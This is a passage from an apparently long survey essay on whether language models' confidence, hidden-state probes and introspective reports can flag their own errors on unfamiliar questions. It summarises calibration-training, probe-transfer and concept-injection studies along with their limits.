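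Confidence can still be informative before anyone has checked it. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts ranked open conjectures better than chance before anyone knew which ones it would solve. Researchers could establish this only by checking its proofs afterward. Without such a check, users have to rely on evidence from other kinds of questions and hope it carries over.

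## Does confidence learned on familiar questions carry over to unfamiliar ones?

Researchers can test whether confidence carries over by training a model's confidence on one set of questions and measuring it on another. Such training usually improves calibration on the new questions too. It helps the model less with picking out its wrong answers, and it may help least with the errors the model makes most consistently.

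### What ten small models learned

Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026), in *LLMs Learn different forms of metacognition when trained to predict their own accuracy*, trained ten open models, most of them with 3 to 9 billion parameters, to predict how well they would do on a multiple-choice question before answering it. Kadavath and colleagues had the same aim with P(IK), but Yax and colleagues also wanted to know what such a prediction is based on. Their questions covered academic subjects, medicine and arithmetic. They kept whole topics out of training, so a model trained on surgery and pharmacology, for example, was tested on ophthalmology.

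Before training, researchers asked each model to state its chance of success as a percentage. On the held-out topics, these percentages had a correlation of 0.04 with the models' accuracy, where 0 means no straight-line relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The researchers then adjusted each model and added a probe, a small formula that turns the network's hidden state (the numbers it computes between input and output) into a prediction. The correlation rose to 0.73.

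Training may not explain the whole difference, because the method also changed from a stated percentage to a probe. An untrained probe produces arbitrary numbers, so it could not serve as the baseline. The models also received the questions as plain text, without the conversation format that chat models normally use, which may have made their stated percentages worse.

Yax and colleagues compared the predictions with two properties of a model's answer. Accuracy is the probability the model gives to the right option. Output consistency is

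1 − *H*/ln *M*

where *H* is the entropy of the model's probabilities over the options and *M* is the number of options. It is 0 when every option is equally likely and 1 when one option has all the probability. The table works out both measures for four invented cases.

| Probability of the right option | Probabilities of the three wrong options | Accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25%, 25%, 25% | 0.25 | 0 |
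| 50% | 50%, 0%, 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 97% | 1%, 1%, 1% | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 1% | 97%, 1%, 1% | 0.01 | 0.88 |

The model is equally consistent in the last two cases, although it is almost always right in one and almost always wrong in the other. A model that had learned the old German tenancy rule would in effect have moved from the third row to the fourth on January 1, 2025, with no change in its output.

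On the held-out medical topics, the accuracy predicted by one of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, correlated more strongly with its consistency (0.94) than with its actual accuracy (0.81). The model predicted high accuracy for questions it reliably got right, but also for many it reliably got wrong. It never predicted an accuracy below 25%, the score for random guessing, although its accuracy on many questions was lower than that. On arithmetic, its predictions correlated more strongly with accuracy (0.99) than with consistency (0.84).

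Most of the other models showed the same pattern, and Yax and colleagues suspected that the cause was how much the test questions differed from the training questions. The held-out arithmetic topic was multiplication by a one-digit number, and training had included similar questions on addition of one-digit numbers and multiplication by two-digit ones. Training had no questions that similar to the ones on philosophy and ophthalmology.

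Every trained model received the test questions from every dataset. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence still tracked accuracy on arithmetic questions, but it tracked consistency on academic and medical questions. For models trained on academic or medical questions, confidence tracked consistency on every dataset.

They also measured the distance of each of 38,581 test questions from each training set. A separate model turned each question into a list of numbers, and a test question's distance was its average distance to the 100 nearest training questions. The farther away a question was, the more closely the prediction matched consistency rather than accuracy. The correlation was 0.49, so distance accounts for about a quarter of the variation. Distance from the training data is therefore only a rough guide to how much to trust the prediction.

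The models learned to predict their consistency early in training and their accuracy later. On academic and medical subjects, they learned to predict accuracy only for the training questions, where their predictions eventually became almost perfect. Yax and colleagues explain that a model can compute its consistency on any question, but its record of right and wrong answers covers only questions it has seen marked. They compare relying on that record for new questions to guessing someone's taste in food from their taste in films.

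They conclude that errors made with high consistency "may not be detectable from the inside", because a model may give a false answer as consistently as a true one. The experiment shows only which signal this kind of training picked up, and does not rule out others that a different method might find. They did rule out one simple explanation, that the probe had copied the output probabilities from the end of the network. When they placed the probe halfway through the network, its predictions on academic and medical questions still followed consistency.

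Predictions that follow consistency are still useful, because a competent model's consistent answers are mostly right. That is why Qwen's predictions on medical questions still correlated with its accuracy at 0.81.

The models in this experiment were small, and they chose among fixed options without any written reasoning. A larger model that works through a case in writing might detect a contradiction in its own argument, which this experiment could not test. The confidence training left out the test topics, but the models had probably seen plenty of text about ophthalmology earlier. The questions also covered settled facts, so the results are only indirect evidence about novel cases.

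### How far better calibration travels

Other teams report more encouraging results, but some tested their models on questions much closer to the training questions than others did. The gap is widest in *CALIBER*, a Cohere Labs study in which Finlay, Kurien and colleagues (2026) trained two reasoning models on 30,000 maths problems with numerical answers. Each model stated its confidence before reasoning and again after answering. The training rewarded the first figure for matching the share of the model's attempts at that problem that were right, and the second for matching whether this answer was right.

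Finlay and colleagues then tested the second figure on GPQA (difficult multiple-choice science questions), TriviaQA (general knowledge) and SimpleQA (short factual questions that the models nearly always got wrong). The models had no confidence training on any of these. The table gives the calibration error, which is the gap between confidence and the share of right answers, averaged over groups of answers with similar confidence.

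| Model and test | Right answers after training | Calibration error, before → after | AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, new maths problems | 78% | 0.208 → 0.028 | 0.644 → 0.806 |
| 7B, GPQA | 38% | 0.419 → 0.093 | 0.584 → 0.585 |
| 7B, TriviaQA | 63% | 0.276 → 0.082 | 0.763 → 0.809 |
| 7B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.720 → 0.296 | 0.592 → 0.669 |
| 30B, new maths problems | 82% | 0.137 → 0.022 | 0.609 → 0.797 |
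| 30B, GPQA | 58% | 0.248 → 0.025 | 0.626 → 0.731 |
| 30B, TriviaQA | 57% | 0.298 → 0.111 | 0.597 → 0.857 |
| 30B, SimpleQA | 5% | 0.887 → 0.399 | 0.583 → 0.673 |

Calibration improved on every test, even though learning to judge one's own calculations seems poor preparation for trivia. Improvements in ranking right answers above wrong ones were less consistent. On GPQA, the 7-billion-parameter model's calibration error fell by more than three quarters, but its AUROC, which measures this ranking, stayed the same. A model can get this result by lowering its confidence on everything that looks hard, without getting better at telling which answers are wrong. The 7-billion-parameter model's reasoning did affect its confidence a little. On the three new tests, its confidence rose by an average of about 5 percentage points from the first figure to the second when the answer was right, and fell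 by almost 4 when it was wrong.

Good calibration on familiar questions may not carry over to unfamiliar ones. As one of their comparison methods, Finlay and colleagues trained the 30-billion-parameter model to state its confidence only before reasoning. On new maths problems, its calibration error was 0.023, about as low as CALIBER's. But its AUROC was 0.51, close to chance, and its calibration error rose to 0.76 on SimpleQA. The figures for all four tests are consistent with a model that reports about 80% confidence on every question, which is close to its 83% accuracy on the maths problems.

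In *Improving Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Language Models*, Steyvers, Belem and Smyth (2025) used test questions that were closer to the training questions. They trained GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 3.1 70B on academic questions, school maths and trivia, and tested them on medicine, law and common misconceptions. The academic questions already included some on law and health.

The models were trained to give a confidence figure for an answer and to choose which of two questions they were more likely to get right. Training on one task did not reliably improve the other. After training on both tasks, GPT-4.1-mini's AUROC for its confidence figures rose from 0.71 to 0.79 on medical questions and from 0.58 to 0.66 on legal ones, and its calibration error fell to 0.15 on both sets of questions. On questions about misconceptions, its AUROC rose from 0.67 to 0.76, but its calibration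 error did not improve (0.10 before and 0.13 after).

These gains fit the account by Yax and colleagues, because the training targets were based on how consistent the sampled answers were. Steyvers and colleagues sampled several answers to each question and measured the share that matched the most common one. They then set the target to the accuracy they had observed for answers with similar shares. Given two questions about misconceptions, the trained GPT model picked the one with more consistent answers 71% of the time. When it could answer only one of the two correctly, it picked that one 58% of the time.

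A developer can train a program to estimate a model's confidence from agreement between the model's answers, without an answer key. In *Binary Agreement for Efficient Unsupervised Confidence Calibration of Reasoning LLMs*, Zollo, Wang and Zemel (2026) had a model answer each question twice and recorded only whether the two answers agreed. They trained a program to predict agreement from the model's hidden state behind the first answer, then used further pairs of answers to calibrate its predictions. In use, the model has to answer each question only once.

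They tested this mostly on near neighbours of the training questions:

- Between groups of languages, with maths problems throughout, the calibration error averaged 0.08, against 0.14 for the model's own token probabilities.
- Between two collections of maths problems, it was about 0.10, barely better than token probabilities and twice the error the method had on maths without a shift.
- Among three collections of factual questions, it was 0.16, against 0.29 for token probabilities.

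The method's score provably becomes calibrated as the number of pairs grows, but only as an estimate of the chance that another answer would agree. The proof doesn't cover the chance that the answer is right, and it no longer applies when the new questions come from a different source. Zollo and colleagues acknowledge that if a model is consistently wrong, the score may be wrong too.

A system can also keep adjusting its confidence while in use. Because it adjusts on the new questions themselves, there is almost no gap between the questions it learns from and those it must answer. In *Self-Calibrating Language Models via Test-Time Discriminative Distillation*, Hedna, Strich and colleagues (2026) gave four small models a stream of 2,000 questions from four tests in turn. A program monitored the entropy of each model's output, and a sustained rise triggered an adjustment period of 50 questions.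 During that period, the model rated its answers against alternatives, using a version of P(True), and the program moved the model's stated confidence part of the way towards those ratings.

The method cut calibration error over the whole stream by 56% to 78% without an answer key. With the tests in reverse order, it cut the error by 16% to 60%. The ranking of answers by confidence got worse in three of the four models, leaving AUROCs between 0.52 and 0.64. A reviewer with time to check only the least confident answers would therefore gain little from the method, and would do better without it for those three models.

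The target of the adjustment mattered a great deal. When Hedna and colleagues replaced the self-ratings with raw consistency over ten samples, one model's calibration error rose from 0.17 to 0.43. Steyvers and colleagues had first converted consistency into observed accuracy, which requires an answer key.

The trigger would also miss a change, such as the tenancy amendment, that leaves a model as sure of its answers as before.

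### Overconfidence on hard questions

A question can be hard without being unfamiliar, and difficulty alone can make a model's confidence misleading. The calibration errors before training in the CALIBER results are largest on SimpleQA, where the models were right least often. By calculation, the 30-billion-parameter model's average confidence was about 89% on maths problems, of which it got 75% right. On SimpleQA it was about 92%, and the model got 4% right. (Both averages assume that it was overconfident at every level of confidence.)

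Zollo and colleagues found a similar pattern across 36 combinations of model and test. As accuracy fell, the calibration error of token probabilities and stated percentages rose substantially, while the error of the researchers' agreement-based score stayed fairly steady. GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra's forecasts for open conjectures are an extreme case of overconfidence on hard problems.

Part of this is arithmetic, because a model that reports much the same confidence everywhere must be most overconfident where it is right least often. The consequence is still serious, since a hospital that measures calibration on routine cases may conclude that a system's percentages are sound and then rely on them for the difficult cases, where they are least accurate.

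Confidence training cut the error on SimpleQA by more than half, but the 7-billion-parameter model was still about 35% confident on average in answers that were right 5% of the time. A developer would need marked answers to know how much to lower the model's confidence, though a few hundred would be enough to correct the average.

### When the model itself changes

Developers also update their models, and confidence training that suited one version may not suit the next. Wang, Hofweber and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Evaluating Persistent Calibration Under Evolving Model Knowledge*. For three open models, they trained confidence on versions saved earlier in pretraining and tested it on versions saved later.

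The main test used only questions that one version of the model answered correctly and another answered wrongly. Confidence should be higher for the version with the right answer if it reflects each version's knowledge, but the same for both if it depends only on how hard the question looks.

Reusing an early version's confidence for the later versions still gave an AUROC above 0.8 over all questions, because easy questions tend to stay easy. On the questions where knowledge had changed, the AUROC was 0.5, which is chance. A confidence score can therefore get a good AUROC on an ordinary test by tracking how hard questions are in general, without any information about what the particular model knows.

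Measuring the consistency of the later version's own answers worked better, but it also did worse on questions where knowledge had changed. For one model on quiz questions, its AUROC was 0.89 overall and 0.76 on those questions. Training confidence on the later versions raised the AUROC on those questions to 0.83. That advantage over training on earlier versions largely disappeared on biomedical questions, which neither kind of training had covered.

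If a law firm updates its model with the 2025 tenancy amendment, the model should become more confident in the new answer. But if its confidence training came before the update, it might still express the same confidence on tenancy questions as it used to.

### What unanswerable examples add

A system can learn to recognize when its sources lack an answer by training on labelled examples of questions that a text does not answer. In *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on two models to predict whether a passage contains the answer to a question. Some probes learned from real near misses, such as a question about the Western Bloc paired with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. Others learned from the same questions with the passage deleted.

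The researchers calibrated both kinds of probe on the same labelled examples and tested them on new articles. The near misses raised the AUROC from 0.923 to 0.947 for one model and from 0.904 to 0.934 for the other. Because the calibration data were the same, resetting a threshold could not have produced this gain. The content of the unanswerable examples mattered, which agrees with Li and colleagues' finding that labelled examples of novelty help a classifier mainly with similar novelties.

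When used to filter a model's answers, the probes trained on near misses kept more correct answers, but also more answers to unanswerable questions. They raised the overall score because the first effect was larger.

Thresholds were hard to carry over. In a separate test with invented scenarios, probes almost perfectly ranked texts that contained the needed evidence above texts with an irrelevant sentence within each scenario. But with the threshold from training, their accuracy on new scenarios, averaged over answerable and unanswerable cases, was 64% for one model and 59% for the other. Guessing would score 50%. Accuracy rose to 90% and 92% after Zhang and colleagues reset the threshold using labelled examples from other scenarios.

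A model can sometimes score well on such tests without reading the passage. In one of the datasets, a simple classifier that saw only the question separated answerable from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.98.

These probes also detect whether a text contains an answer, not whether the answer is right, so even a perfect probe would not flag an outdated statute.

### What the four views gain and lose

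The optimists have evidence of transfer. Training on maths problems made confidence more accurate on science and trivia, and training on general subjects helped with medicine and law. If an organization needs to know roughly what share of answers in a new subject will be right, these methods are clearly better than asking a model without this training. But consistency seems to be the signal that carries over most readily, and it cannot distinguish wrong answers the model gives consistently from right ones. Calibration also improved in several tests where the ranking of answers by confidence did not, so the optimists have less evidence that a model can identify its own mistakes.

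The experiment by Yax and colleagues is the best support so far from actual language models for doubting that past cases can show where they stop applying. The models learned from labelled mistakes, but what they learned did not carry far beyond the training questions. We would expect this if labelled cases contain little information about cases unlike them. The experiment does not prove that past cases cannot show their limits, and doubters still have to explain why confidence trained on one subject is useful at all in another. The likely explanation is that many errors on new subjects come from ordinary gaps in knowledge, which make a model's answers vary.

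The argument that models are rewarded for guessing had lacked an experiment that changed the reward, which Finlay and colleagues provide. When they rewarded only right answers, calibration error rose on all four tests at both model sizes. Adding rewards for accurate confidence reduced the error sharply and lowered accuracy on maths problems by less than two percentage points. The experiment measured stated confidence instead of abstention, so it supports only part of the argument. Better rewards also have a limit. Yax and colleagues penalized every inaccurate prediction directly, yet on distant questions their models still gave high predictions to answers that were reliably wrong.

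Two of the methods improved calibration on new questions without an answer key, which slightly weakens the case for outside checks. Supporters of such checks can reply that only an answer key showed which methods had worked, and that a plausible choice of target had made one model's calibration much worse. But outside checks also have a weakness when the checker is another language model. Wang and colleagues tested a separate model that judges other models' answers. On questions where knowledge had changed, it did about as well as confidence trained on the later versions of the smallest model, but it did worse for the two larger models because it more often lacked the knowledge to answer the questions itself.

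## Do a model's internal states mark its errors, and can it read them?

A model's hidden states may contain signs of an error that do not appear in its answer or its stated confidence. If an outside program could find those signs in unfamiliar cases, it could warn users without relying on what the model reports about itself. Researchers have used separate experiments to study whether the model itself can detect the same signs.

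### How a correctness probe works

The usual tool is a linear probe, which predicts whether an answer is right from a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, trained such probes for three small open models. Their method has three steps:

1. The model answers a set of questions, and a second language model marks each answer by comparing it with the known one.
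2. The researchers record the model's hidden state at the end of each answer. In Qwen 2.5 7B, this is a list of 3,584 numbers.
3. They fit a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for right answers and low for wrong ones.

The probe's estimate is

1/(1 + *e*^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

where *w*·*h* is the weighted sum of the hidden state and *b* is a constant. A total of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a total of 2 gives 88%. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds almost nothing to the cost of an answer.

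A probe learns whatever separates the answers marked right from those marked wrong, which may not be correctness. Suppose a model gets most history questions right and most chemistry questions wrong. A probe trained on both could score well just by detecting the topic. It could also rely on how hard the question looks or on the style of the answer.

The style of a model's written reasoning can predict its errors almost as well as a probe. In *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures*, Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) trained more complex probes, themselves small neural networks, on the hidden states of two Qwen3 models solving hard maths problems. The probes separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81. A program without access to the hidden states scored 0.78 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger one, using eleven features of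 the written reasoning, such as sentence length and how often the model checked its work or backtracked. Adding the probe's score to these features improved the prediction, so the hidden states contained some extra information, but much less than one might infer from the probes' AUROC alone.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) points out that if two labels agree on every training example, the examples cannot show which one a probe has learned. In German tenancy cases decided before 2025, "this answer is right" and "this answer follows the old rule" are true of the same answers. A probe trained on those cases might still rate answers that follow the old rule as right in 2025, and testing it on more old cases would not reveal the problem.

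### Probes on unfamiliar tasks

Azizian and colleagues trained a probe on each of seven sets of questions, covering general knowledge, reading comprehension, biology and maths, and tested it on the other six. Probes transferred fairly well among three sets of factual questions. In most other pairings, the probe did much worse than one trained on the target set, and the biology and maths sets had little in common with the rest.

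The researchers explain this geometrically. A probe's weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and the probe measures only how far a hidden state lies along that direction. If correct and incorrect biology answers differ in a direction orthogonal (at right angles) to the one for trivia, the trivia probe cannot separate them. Cosine similarity measures how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are orthogonal.

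Most pairs of probes had a similarity below 0.5. The probes for two sets of factual questions, TriviaQA and Natural Questions, had a similarity above 0.7 and transferred well. Across all pairs, similarity and transfer had a correlation of 0.59, so similarity accounts for about 35% of the variation in transfer. A correlation cannot establish Azizian and colleagues' claim that the geometry causes the failures. "Orthogonal" is also a strong word for some of these pairs. A similarity of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees, while two random directions in a space this large would usually have a similarity within a few hundredths of zero.

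Training on more tasks did not fix the problem. Probes trained on six sets still did much worse on the seventh. Even the combination of the six existing directions that best fitted marked answers from the seventh set fell short of a probe trained on that set from scratch. A more flexible probe, made of 16 small networks, did no better than a linear one. But a single probe trained on all seven sets did only slightly worse than seven separate probes. One probe could therefore serve many tasks, but each unfamiliar task needed marked answers of its own.

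A developer can respond by setting a stricter threshold. Azizian and colleagues wanted their probes to miss no more than 30% of wrong answers on an unfamiliar task. With the ordinary threshold, the probes missed 34% on average, and in a fifth of the tests they missed about 69% or more. A strict version of conformal prediction, designed for use across several tasks, cut the average to 9%, but it also flagged 76% of the right answers.

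Earlier studies, as Azizian and colleagues recount, disagree about whether probes work on kinds of statements they weren't trained on. In 2023, Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes on true and false statements about several subjects and could predict whether statements about another subject were true. When Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann repeated the experiment with negated statements, such as "Paris is not in Germany", accuracy fell by about 20%.

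Many novel cases differ less from past ones than maths differs from trivia. A probe trained on tenancy law might keep much of its accuracy on a new kind of lease dispute, because the subject is the same. But the negated statements suggest that a small change that reverses the right answer can also make a probe less accurate.

### Whether a program is right and whether a verdict on it is right

Computer programs make a convenient test because researchers can run them to check whether they work. In *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026) had two open models, Qwen3-Coder-30B and gpt-oss-20b, write ten programs for each problem. Each model then judged whether each of its own programs was correct, answering only "Yes" or "No".

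The researchers tried to predict both whether the program was right and whether the model's verdict on it was right. If a program fails its tests and the model answers "No", the program is wrong but the verdict is right. Someone deciding which programs to test needs the first prediction, and someone deciding whether to trust the model as a reviewer needs the second. The models were mediocre reviewers, with an accuracy of 57% to 74%, where guessing would give 50%.

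Campos and colleagues trained predictors in one setting and tested them in another. The settings differed either in programming language (Python, C++ or Java) or in benchmark (algorithmic puzzles or practical tasks that use software libraries). The table gives the AUROC for predicting whether Qwen3-Coder's verdicts were right.

| Predictor | Same language | New language | Trained on puzzles, tested on practical tasks | Trained on practical tasks, tested on puzzles |
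|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output confidence | 0.644 | 0.643 | 0.552 | 0.669 |
| Ordinary probe | 0.761 | 0.668 | 0.480 | 0.516 |
| Localized probe | 0.758 | 0.728 | 0.485 | 0.695 |

Output confidence is the probability the model gave to its own "Yes" or "No". The localized probe uses only the part of the hidden state that controls the verdict. To find that part, the researchers ran the model on two programs, copied a piece of the hidden state from the first run into the second, and checked whether the second run now produced the first run's verdict. They searched for the six dimensions that best transferred the verdict and trained the probe on them.

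In a new language, the localized probe still scored about 0.09 higher than output confidence. It also beat the best other method for each language pair, by 0.04 on average. For gpt-oss, localizing the probe gave no significant advantage, but an ordinary probe still scored 0.668 in a new language, while output confidence scored 0.536, close to chance. Both models' hidden states therefore contained information about the reliability of their verdicts that their output probabilities did not show, and some of it carried over to another language.

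Little of this performance carried over to another benchmark. Both Qwen3-Coder probes scored slightly below chance when trained on puzzles and tested on practical tasks. For gpt-oss, every method scored between 0.48 and 0.61, both from puzzles to practical tasks and the reverse. A company that validated a probe on one kind of programming work could not assume it would work on another.

Researchers can find where a model makes a decision without learning whether the decision is right. In some layers of gpt-oss, copying the six dimensions changed the verdict as intended more than 90% of the time. But the localized probe, which was trained on those dimensions, scored only 0.52 to 0.58 in a new language, no better than a probe trained on six random dimensions.

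### Hard problems and wrong answers

Predictions of whether the program itself was right transferred better between benchmarks, with AUROCs of 0.58 to 0.82. Much of this success came from recognizing problems the model tends to fail.

A predictor can get a high AUROC just by recognizing which problems are hard. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model writes ten programs for each of 20 problems. It gets nine of the ten right on each of ten easy problems, and one of the ten right on each of ten hard problems. The predictor gives every program for an easy problem the same high score and every program for a hard problem the same low score. If we pick one right and one wrong program at random, there is an 81% chance that the right one comes from an easy problem and the wrong one from a hard problem, so the right one scores higher. There is an 18% chance that both come from equally hard problems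 and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.90, although the predictor cannot tell right programs from wrong ones for the same problem.

Campos and colleagues measured this by comparing programs written for the same problem. In a new language, the AUROC within problems was only 0.58 to 0.64, compared with 0.67 to 0.81 when they pooled all the programs. They also trained a probe on Qwen3-Coder's hidden state after it had processed the problem but before it wrote any code. In a familiar language, this probe scored 0.891, as good as the 0.886 for a probe that also had the finished code. But for gpt-oss, adding the code raised the score from 0.720 to 0.851.

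A signal of difficulty is useful for deciding which problems to send to a reviewer, but not much use for choosing among several answers to one question or catching a mistake in a case that looks easy. The altered history of the young man with chest pain looks easy because it closely resembles one that the model diagnoses correctly.

Subhnil and colleagues found a similar weakness in maths. They restarted each failed attempt from several points and recorded how often the model still reached the right answer. In some attempts, restarts could still succeed up to one particular step, after which almost all of them failed. The larger model's probe, set to flag anything it rated below 50%, missed 81% of these failures, compared with 47% of the failures in which a restart could still succeed from every point tested.

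The researchers also used probes to try to locate the fatal step. No single probe beat a rule that always placed the step the same fraction of the way through the reasoning. An average of several probes beat the rule in one of two versions, so the model's internal states may contain some information about the step. The researchers suspect that the labels, which were based on 4 to 16 restarts at each point, were too noisy for the probes to do better.

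A probe's scores also depend on how researchers train it. The standard probe usually scored attempts that a single step had ruined higher than attempts that were still recoverable. A second probe, which used the same hidden states but was trained partly on the restart results, usually scored the recoverable attempts higher. A probe's score therefore doesn't directly measure how the model rates its own answer.

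### Can a model detect a change in its own state?

A model may be unable to report information that an outside program can find in its hidden states. Researchers often call the ability to report such information introspection, or more broadly metacognition, but they have no agreed definition and their findings conflict, according to the survey *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026).

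*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets out four conditions for a model's report about its internal state to count as introspective awareness. The report must be accurate, and it must change if the state changes. The state must influence the report internally, not just through conclusions the model draws from its own earlier output. The model must also represent the state as its own. Suppose researchers push a model towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then produce "love" simply because that word has become likely. This would not meet the last condition, because the model need not have detected anything unusual beforehand.

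Lindsey's main experiment, which Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* first published in October 2025, has three steps:

1. Record the model's activations, the numbers in its hidden states, for the request "Tell me about" followed by a word, such as "dust". Subtract the average for other words, which leaves a pattern specific to "dust".
2. Tell the model that researchers may inject thoughts into its network, and ask whether it detects one.
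3. Add the pattern to the model's activations while it processes the question and answers.

An answer counted as a success only if the model correctly identified the concept and reported the injection before naming it, since otherwise the model could have inferred the injection from its own text. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. Injections did not make the model more likely to answer "yes" to unrelated yes-or-no questions, so a general bias toward "yes" does not explain its reports.

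The model failed most trials. After Lindsey injected the concept "ocean", it answered, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." The results also depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 answers out of 50 suggested it had detected the injection.

In another experiment, closer to error detection, Lindsey inserted an out-of-place word, "bread", as if the model had written it. The model then described the word as an accident. When Lindsey also injected the concept of bread into the model's internal state at an earlier point, the model described the word as intended. This suggests that the model compared the output with its earlier internal state. Such a comparison could catch a slip but not a mistaken belief. For example, if a model has learned the old German tenancy rule,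 its wrong answer matches its internal state.

### Simpler explanations for apparent introspection

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, argue that results like these have simpler explanations. They set two conditions for introspection. The model's report must depend on internal information that nobody could work out from the input alone, a condition they call privileged access. The model must also represent something about its own states, not merely use them. Every computation in a model uses hidden states, so a task can depend on them without requiring introspection.

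They first re-examined a 2025 experiment in which Li Ji-An and colleagues gave a model short descriptions of actions, such as telling a crying baby that you love her. The experimenters measured how far the model's hidden state for each description lay along a chosen direction and labelled the result high or low. They then showed the model labelled examples and asked it to label new descriptions. The model did better than chance, which the experimenters took as evidence that it could monitor its own activations.

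But a model could also succeed by working out what the labelled sentences have in common. One of the directions came from a probe trained to separate ethical violations from acceptable actions, so a model could do well just by judging the ethics of each sentence. Singh and colleagues trained a new probe on the same sentences with their ethical labels shuffled. Its output still depended on the hidden states but no longer matched any obvious meaning. The model's accuracy fell close to that of always guessing the more common label.

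Other directions came from the main patterns of variation in the hidden states, without any ethical labels. For these directions, Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the model's initial representation of each word, before the network had processed the sentence. The classifier predicted the labels at least as well as the model did. These controls show that success on the original task is not evidence that the model can access its states. They don't prove that it lacks access, since a direction with no clear meaning may be hard to learn from a few examples.

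The same objection applied to an experiment closer to the problem of outdated precedent. Noam Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues gave models a document that contradicted a fact they had learned, for example by saying that Rome is the capital of France. The models then had to predict, in three categories, how strongly their internal states favoured the learned fact or the document's claim. Singh and colleagues trained classifiers on just two names from each example, such as "France" and "Rome", without the document. For Llama 3 70B, the classifiers were right about the learned fact 50% of the time, while the model itself was right 46% of the time. The models may have relied on something as simple as how common each name is.

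Lindsey's injections satisfy the condition of privileged access, because the text is the same with and without them. Singh and colleagues asked what the models were detecting. They added trials with no injection, in which the prompt told the model that it was obsessed with a concept and that everything it wanted to say related to that concept. A model that can detect interference with its activations should not report an injection in these trials, but one that detects only that something is odd may do so.

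Singh and colleagues could not test Claude because outsiders have no access to its activations. They reproduced Lindsey's basic result in two open models, Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B, with some correct detections and very few false ones. But both models also often reported an injection when only the prompt had been changed. The researchers then gave the models three answers to choose from: a change to the prompt, a change to the activations, or neither. Llama's accuracy was near chance and it favoured a change to the activations, while Qwen mostly chose neither.

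The remaining finding is that some models can detect a general anomaly in their processing. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could often tell that something was unusual without reliably identifying the injected concept. Lindsey's tests also hint at this, since strong random patterns, which represent no known concept, led Claude Opus 4.1 to report an injection in 9 of 100 trials.

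Training affects how well models do this. Macar, who co-led a study of the mechanisms behind Lindsey's results, reports that models that have only been pretrained lack the ability, which emerges in later training. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) cites an experiment in which a small amount of further training raised detection to up to 95.5%, with no false alarms. The trained models named the concept correctly in up to 71.2% of trials, though they had not been trained on it. Future models may therefore detect injections far more reliably than Claude Opus 4.1 did.

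These experiments tested whether models could detect injected concepts, not wrong answers. A general mechanism for detecting anomalies could help if a new case disturbs the model's processing, but probably not if the case looks ordinary, like the German tenant's email.

### Predicting success at whole tasks

Casey Barkan, Sid Black and Oliver Sourbut ran a more practical test in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, where models predicted whether they would solve programming tasks before attempting them. Every model tested was overconfident on a set of 1,140 short tasks, but most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they could solve from the others.

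The researchers then offered models nine paid contracts in a row. Success earned $1, failure cost $1, and half the tasks were within the model's ability. The models saw the results of the contracts they had accepted, but at the ninth contract their average forecast of success was still above 50%. Claude Sonnet 3.5 nevertheless made more money as it went on because it learned to decline about half the contracts. It did not get better at telling which tasks it could do.

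In a third experiment, models worked on longer software repairs and gave a new forecast after each action. Every Claude Sonnet model became more overconfident on average, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the forecasts to improve as the models learned more about the task. Their confidence rose quickly on repairs that eventually succeeded, but it also rose, more slowly, on those that failed. Only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. These models date from 2024 and 2025, and in the first two experiments the researchers turned off reasoning before the forecast, so current models may do better.

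*The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025) asked models to write a multiple-choice question that they would probably get wrong. Nearly all wrote factual questions whose answers they clearly knew.

### Flags that do not need introspection

A flag that marks likely errors can be useful even if the model has no access to its own states. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) points out that people often report low confidence because a question looks hard, regardless of what they know about it. A model can do the same, and this will make its confidence more reliable. An outside program can also use such cues, and a probe can use hidden states that the model may be unable to describe. A hospital needs to know how many errors a flag catches and how many false alarms it raises, and it can measure both without knowing whether the model introspects.

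Overall agreement between a model's self-assessments and its results can be misleading, so a test also needs to measure how many errors the model flags and how many of its flags are false alarms. Park and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Flash trivia questions and asked separately whether it knew each answer. It answered 93% of the questions correctly, and its self-assessments matched the results 91% of the time. A model with the same accuracy that always answered "yes" would have matched 93% of the time. By calculation, Gemini flagged only about 12% of its errors, and 77% of its flags were false alarms.

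Perfect introspection would not guarantee that a model flags its errors either. A model that is confident in an outdated legal rule would accurately report that confidence. It could learn that the rule had changed only from information about the law.

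## Can models find the mistakes in original work?

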